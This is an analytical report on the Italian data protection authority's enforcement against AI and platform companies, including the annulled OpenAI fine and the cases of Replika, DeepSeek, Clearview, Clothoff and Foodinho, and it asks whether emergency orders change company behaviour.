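OpenAI challenged decision 755 in court on ten grounds. This automatically suspended the campaign, and in March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the decision because the Garante had not been competent to take it.

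The dispute was about which date determines competence. If it is the date of the violations, Italy was competent, because the board dated them between 30 November 2022 and 15 May 2023, when OpenAI had no lead authority. If it is the date proceedings opened, Italy was also competent, because they opened on 26 January 2024, twenty days before Ireland became the lead authority on 15 February. If it is the date of the final decision, 2 November 2024, Ireland was competent.

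The GDPR doesn't say what happens when a company establishes itself in the EU during a case. Colla relied on a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion, which she considered an authoritative guide. The EDPB had written that a pending case then passes to the new lead authority, unless an authority has already taken its final decision. In her view, the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it over in February 2024.

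The board discussed this opinion in decision 755. It argued that the rule applied only to continuing violations, those still going on when the lead authority took over. Missing a 72-hour deadline, for instance, is a completed violation once the deadline passes, whereas a chatbot may go on generating false information about people for years. The board therefore kept the five violations it regarded as completed and sent Ireland a sixth charge, about ChatGPT's inaccurate answers, along with the question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

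Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. The EDPB had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations, and she pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". A long violation is more likely to overlap with a company's move. She also objected that an authority would have to examine the nature of a violation, which is part of the merits, before it knew whether it could hear the case. Two authorities could also end up sharing one case, as had happened here. Other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

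The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should apply. Colla replied that OpenAI's new establishment in the EU was a change in the facts, not in the law.

The board did not apply this distinction consistently in Decision 755. It wrote that the transparency violation was complete on 30 November 2022 and was not continuing. But when it set the fine, it described the violations as lasting four months and ending only because the Garante intervened. Under the European Court of Human Rights definition the board quoted, an omission that lasts for some time is continuing. The board could fairly reply that this violation had at least ended before Ireland took over, but the EDPB's rule covers any pending case.

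However, the judgment oddly leaves it to the Irish authority to punish OpenAI for two failures towards the Garante itself. OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante and had not carried out its order. Colla did not discuss these two violations separately.

Because the judge accepted OpenAI's first ground, she did not rule on the other nine, which covered the date from which the GDPR applied, all five violations, and the size of the fine. The judgment therefore leaves open whether the board's findings against OpenAI were correct, and it does not affect the 2023 suspension order. It is still a serious defeat for the Garante, and for Cerrina Feroni as the rapporteur, because the EDPB had clearly warned the board in its opinion. The Garante would have kept some influence if it had handed the case over, since it could have commented on Ireland's draft decision.

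### The questions left to Ireland and the EDPB

The EDPB's task force addressed the charge about inaccurate answers in a May 2024 report, which the board cited in decision 755. It observed that OpenAI trains its models to generate text, not necessarily to give accurate information, but that users are likely to take the answers as accurate. OpenAI must therefore explain clearly how unreliable the answers can be, though a warning does not release it from the GDPR's accuracy principle. The task force did not settle how a company can comply with that principle when it cannot fully control what its model generates.

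The Irish authority had asked the EDPB for a general opinion on AI models, which the EDPB adopted on 17 December 2024, six weeks after decision 755. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify training on personal data if the company passes the three-step test. It also said that a trained model is not always anonymous, and warned that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful too. The opinion gave OpenAI's choice of legal basis some support in principle, but the EDPB did not assess whether OpenAI passes the test.

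The Irish authority, as the lead authority, is responsible for that assessment. It is unclear whether the Irish authority has ruled on the Italian files, or whether the Garante has appealed the Rome judgment to the Court of Cassation.

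## Do the Garante's orders change what AI companies do? The other cases

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the suspension order. The fine played no part in this, because it came a year and a half later, and a court then annulled it. But OpenAI clearly wanted to keep its Italian users, and the Garante has also acted against companies that cared much less about Italy.

### TikTok and Clearview AI

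The Garante imposed an emergency block on TikTok two years before it imposed one on a chatbot. A ten-year-old girl in Palermo had died, reportedly while copying a challenge from the app. On 22 January 2021 the Garante barred TikTok from processing the data of anyone in Italy whose age the company had not established with certainty. TikTok had its EU base in Ireland, so the Garante relied on its power to act alone in urgent cases.

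TikTok complied. From 9 February it asked its more than 12 million Italian users to re-enter their date of birth, and by late April it had removed over 500,000 accounts that probably belonged to children under 13. Few of the Garante's orders have had such a clear result. But about 400,000 of these users had entered their real age, and a child who lied could usually stay. The Garante has asked for stronger age checks ever since, including from chatbot makers.

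Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the public web and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces, reacted very differently. In 2022 the Garante fined it €20 million for doing this without a legal basis, banned it from collecting more images of people in Italy, and told it to delete those it had. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. It is not known to have paid the fine or deleted any images. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questioned OpenAI's €15 million fine partly because it was close in size to Clearview's. In practice the smaller fine had more effect, because OpenAI at least had to provide a guarantee for it.

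The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and the Garante can act at once against those with no EU establishment. But its fines against them are hard to collect, because a company without an office, staff or bank account in Italy has little there that the state can seize, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines.

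### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the suspension order against ChatGPT, Stanzione used his emergency power to limit Luka's processing of data on people in Italy.

He acted mainly to protect children. Luka told the Garante that Replika was for adults only, but Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that the sign-up page asked only for a name, an email address and gender. Replika didn't block users who told the chatbot they were minors, and it could send them sexually explicit replies. Luka later said its mobile app had an age gate at the time, but the board found no age check of any kind.

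Luka blocked Italian users from the app and the website. It twice asked the Garante to lift the order, and on 22 June 2023 the board suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to ask for users' age on every sign-up page and stop a rejected child from immediately entering a different date of birth. It also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. Finally, it had to show an updated privacy policy before sign-up and give people an easy way to exercise their data rights.

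In July Luka said it had done all this. It had also promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to offer romantic ones only in a paid version, where the payment card would serve as a further age check.

The board fined Luka almost two years later, on 10 April 2025, for its practices on the day of the block. Scorza was the rapporteur, and Cerrina Feroni took part as a member. The board found that Luka had not identified the legal basis for each use of data, properly informed users or checked their age. Luka had not replied to the notice of alleged breaches. The published decision omits the amount of the fine because Luka has appealed, but Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, gives it as €5 million.

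The decision is also the best evidence of what an emergency order achieves, because the Garante tested Luka's changes. A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later correct it in the profile and keep chatting. After a failed age check, users were supposed to wait 24 hours, but in a private browser window they could sign up at once with another email address, even one that didn't exist. Luka had described software that would recognise minors from their conversations, but in the tests the chatbot asked about age only in special cases, such as when a user clearly said they were under 18. The privacy policy now explained the legal bases but was still available only in English.

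Replika was therefore safer for children than in 2023, but a twelve-year-old could still use it with some effort. The promise to end sexual conversations may have mattered more than the age checks, since it would also protect children who got past them. The board didn't report in its decision whether Luka kept the promise. It gave Luka thirty days to fix the age checks and the privacy policy.

Luka had tried to move the case out of Italy. In May 2023 it said it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where staff made decisions about data and the language model. If this was true, the Dutch authority should have led the case. The board rejected the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante had a stronger claim to jurisdiction over Luka than over OpenAI, whose Irish establishment nobody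 disputed by the time of the fine.

But Luka did not receive the notice of alleged breaches until almost thirteen months after the block. In January 2026, the Court of Cassation held that a 120-day limit in the sanctioning phase is binding, according to Legance's *Italian Data Protection has mandatory time limits for exercising its sanctioning powers*. Luka could try to use this ruling, but much depends on when the 120 days start. In a marketing case in September 2025, a Rome court held that they start only once the authority fully knows the facts, according to the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). Luka has also asked the court to suspend the decision during the appeal, and no judgment is known. Meanwhile, the Garante has opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

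### DeepSeek and Clothoff

Cerrina Feroni was the rapporteur for the order against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from which sources and on what legal basis. It also asked whether they kept the data on servers in China, according to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025).

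The companies answered the next day. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. In its press release on the block, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante calls this reply wholly insufficient. On 30 January the board ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

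The board was right that the GDPR applied. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores, so it must have offered it there, and people in Italy could still use the website. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several other breaches that are easy to check. The privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and the companies had no representative in the EU.

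The order is weaker on security. It treats storing data in China as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep data secure, without naming any specific weakness in DeepSeek's systems. It also shows signs of haste. It dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order, and calls the limitation "definitive" although the investigation had only just begun. The board could have imposed a provisional limitation, as Stanzione had done with Replika and ChatGPT.

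The Garante sent the order to the Italian embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee cooperation. The companies evidently received it, because they told the Garante that they had no technical means of blocking access from Italy. This is hard to believe, since Luka had blocked Italian users from its app and website, and so had OpenAI. Websites routinely filter visitors by country, and although some users get around this with a VPN, most don't.

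The companies removed the app after receiving the first questions, perhaps to support their claim that they were not in the Italian market. The order records that the app was already gone, yet Garante privacy counts its removal as partial compliance with the order. The order therefore achieved less than the earlier request for information. The companies also refused to close the website to Italian users, so Cross-Border Data Forum goes too far in describing DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market".

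The block could not have kept DeepSeek's technology out of Italy. Datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out that anyone may use and modify the company's model. An Italian company can run it on its own servers without sending data to China. The order doesn't forbid this arrangement, which is arguably better for privacy.

The order did affect other regulators. The Greek, Austrian and French authorities opened their own investigations. On 19 February 2025 the EDPB extended its ChatGPT task force to other generative AI cases outside the one-stop shop, and the members discussed joint action against companies with no EU establishment. The Garante is not known to have fined DeepSeek. Disobeying such an order is also a crime under Italian law, but this poses little threat to managers in Hangzhou.

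Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, is even harder to reach because the company behind it is based in the British Virgin Islands. On 1 October 2025 the Garante provisionally barred it from processing the data of people in Italy. The case for urgency was strong, because the victims, most of them women and some of them children, had not consented and could not protect themselves by leaving the service. The company is not known to have replied. When the Garante issued a general warning about deepfakes in December, it still counted Clothoff among the platforms people were using, according to its *Relazione sull’attività 2025*.

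### Companies and authorities inside Italy

The Garante has more power over organisations that use AI in Italy. In July 2021 it fined the Italian subsidiary of the delivery service Deliveroo €2.5 million for how its software managed about 8,000 riders.

The software gave riders early access to the shift calendar if they turned up for the shifts they had booked and worked at the busiest times. Other riders often found the best hours taken. The software also chose a rider for each food order, taking into account where the riders were and what vehicles they used. For this, the app recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds.

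In December 2020 a court in Bologna found this ranking discriminatory because it treated a rider who was ill or on strike like one who had simply not shown up. The Garante objected more broadly that Deliveroo had not properly explained the system to its riders, had collected too much data about them and had kept it too long. It required Deliveroo to let riders contest automated decisions before a human, and to check regularly whether the software made errors or discriminated.

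The fine's effect is hard to judge. Deliveroo had already dropped the shift ranking in late 2020, while the Garante was investigating and the riders' unions were suing. The inquiry may have contributed, but the unions probably deserve at least as much credit. It is unclear whether Deliveroo has paid.

The case of Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy, is more worrying. The Garante fined it €2.6 million in June 2021 over a similar system, which gave riders a score based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants. A Milan court annulled the fine because it was too high. The Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 2023, ruling that a judge can reduce an excessive fine instead of cancelling it.

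In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. It found that the company still made automated decisions about riders without the required safeguards. Foodinho had also used facial recognition to identify riders and tracked their location when they were not working. The inquiry began after a 26-year-old rider died in a road accident in Florence and the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The first fine had evidently not been enough to make Foodinho comply, but the Garante could at least inspect the company, catch it a second time and ban the facial recognition.

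The Garante also acts against public authorities. In January 2024 it fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two EU-funded research projects. In one, the city recorded video and sound in the streets so that software could detect dangerous situations. Passers-by could not have known that software was analysing their conversations. In the other, the city collected posts and comments from Twitter and YouTube to look for hate speech that might point to threats against places of worship. The Garante found that the city had no legal basis for this and had not properly anonymised the data before sharing it. It ordered the city to delete the data.

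In 2025 the Garante also suspended a facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport. The Garante reports that the airport kept the facial data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive, and that the passengers had too little control over it.

### Warnings and guidance

Some of the Garante's actions are meant to prevent harm. In May 2024 it advised website operators on how to stop AI companies from copying personal data from their pages, which is known as web scraping. It suggested that they put such data behind a registration page, forbid scraping in their terms, watch for unusual traffic and instruct automated programs not to access their pages. The advice was sensible, but it was voluntary and left most of the work to the website operators, although the AI companies profit from the data. Some of the measures also work only if the company that wants the data respects them.

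Guidance is more promising where the Garante advises the authorities that will buy or build a system, because changing a specification is much cheaper than changing a finished system. In 2023 it published ten principles for AI in the national health service. Later, during an inquiry into a tender for AI services for the health service, it reminded health authorities of three rules that the Council of State laid down in 2019: patients must be able to learn that an automated process concerns them and how it works, an algorithm may not decide alone, and it may not discriminate. The Garante is also in talks with the health ministry about an AI platform to support primary care. But unless the authorities publish what they changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice made a difference.

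The Garante intervened similarly early with the publisher GEDI, which owned *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and had agreed to share its content with OpenAI. In November 2024 the Garante warned that this could breach the GDPR, because newspaper archives contain many details about people's health, families and criminal cases. Someone who appeared in a crime report in 1995 would not expect an AI company to use it. GEDI replied that it had not yet handed over any content, so the warning came in time, but it is not known what happened to the partnership afterwards.

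An inquiry into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, led to even less. On 8 March 2024 the Garante asked OpenAI how it had trained Sora and whether it planned to offer the tool in the EU. No decision followed, possibly because Ireland's data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead authority three weeks earlier.

The Irish authority was also responsible for Meta's training plan, but the Garante had some influence on it. In 2024 Meta wanted to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, relying on legitimate interest. It paused the plan after the Irish authority intervened. European regulators had found that Meta did not explain the plan well enough and made it too hard to object, including for people without an account. The Garante read Meta's revised documents, proposed changes and told Italians in April 2025 how to object.

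When Meta started training its AI in May 2025, it gave clearer notices, offered a better objection form and removed some identifying details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. These changes were an improvement for hundreds of millions of people, and the Irish authority deserves most of the credit for them. People who missed the notices still had their data used.

Another American social network based in Ireland began training on its users' data on 3 November 2025. The Garante checked that the opt-out switch and form worked, and it published instructions a few days before the start. The company had excluded private messages, payment details and salary information from the training.

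On 18 December 2025 the Garante issued its warning about deepfakes, addressed to anyone who uses AI services to generate content from other people's voices or images. Doing so without a legal basis and without informing the person can breach the GDPR. The warning may help a victim who wants to complain, but it created no new duty, and people who make fake nudes of a classmate are unlikely to read it. The Garante also reminded the providers to build in safeguards but did not order them to.

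### Early protection or symbolic action?

The Cross-Border Data Forum offers arguments for both views. It describes Europe's record on generative AI as one fine, now annulled, and a lot of guidance. That leaves out the fine against Luka for Replika's conduct up to February 2023. But the Forum also argues that regulators can change how companies behave without a lasting fine, and cites the changes to ChatGPT and to Meta's training plan.

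The TikTok, ChatGPT and, with reservations, Replika cases support the view that the Garante gives early protection with little harm. In each case a short order led to changes within weeks or months, long before a court could have ruled. Adults in Italy lost access to Replika for months, and some may have depended on it emotionally. But if the Garante had waited for a complete investigation, children would have had access to a sexual chatbot without safeguards until 2025.

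Clearview, DeepSeek and Clothoff support the view that the Garante's action is largely symbolic. None of them is known to have done what the Garante ordered, except that DeepSeek had already removed its app. Foodinho doesn't fit either view well, because it was fully within the Garante's reach yet broke the rules again.

The Garante reports that it collected more than €37 million in fines from all fields in 2025, but doesn't list who paid. For AI companies abroad, though, losing Italian users has been a better incentive than a fine. Luka made its main changes while it was blocked in Italy, then ignored the notice that led to the fine. The Garante would do better to keep a block in place until it has tested the promised changes itself. It found the flaws in Replika's age checks with little more than a private browser window and an invented email address, and could have done so in summer 2023.
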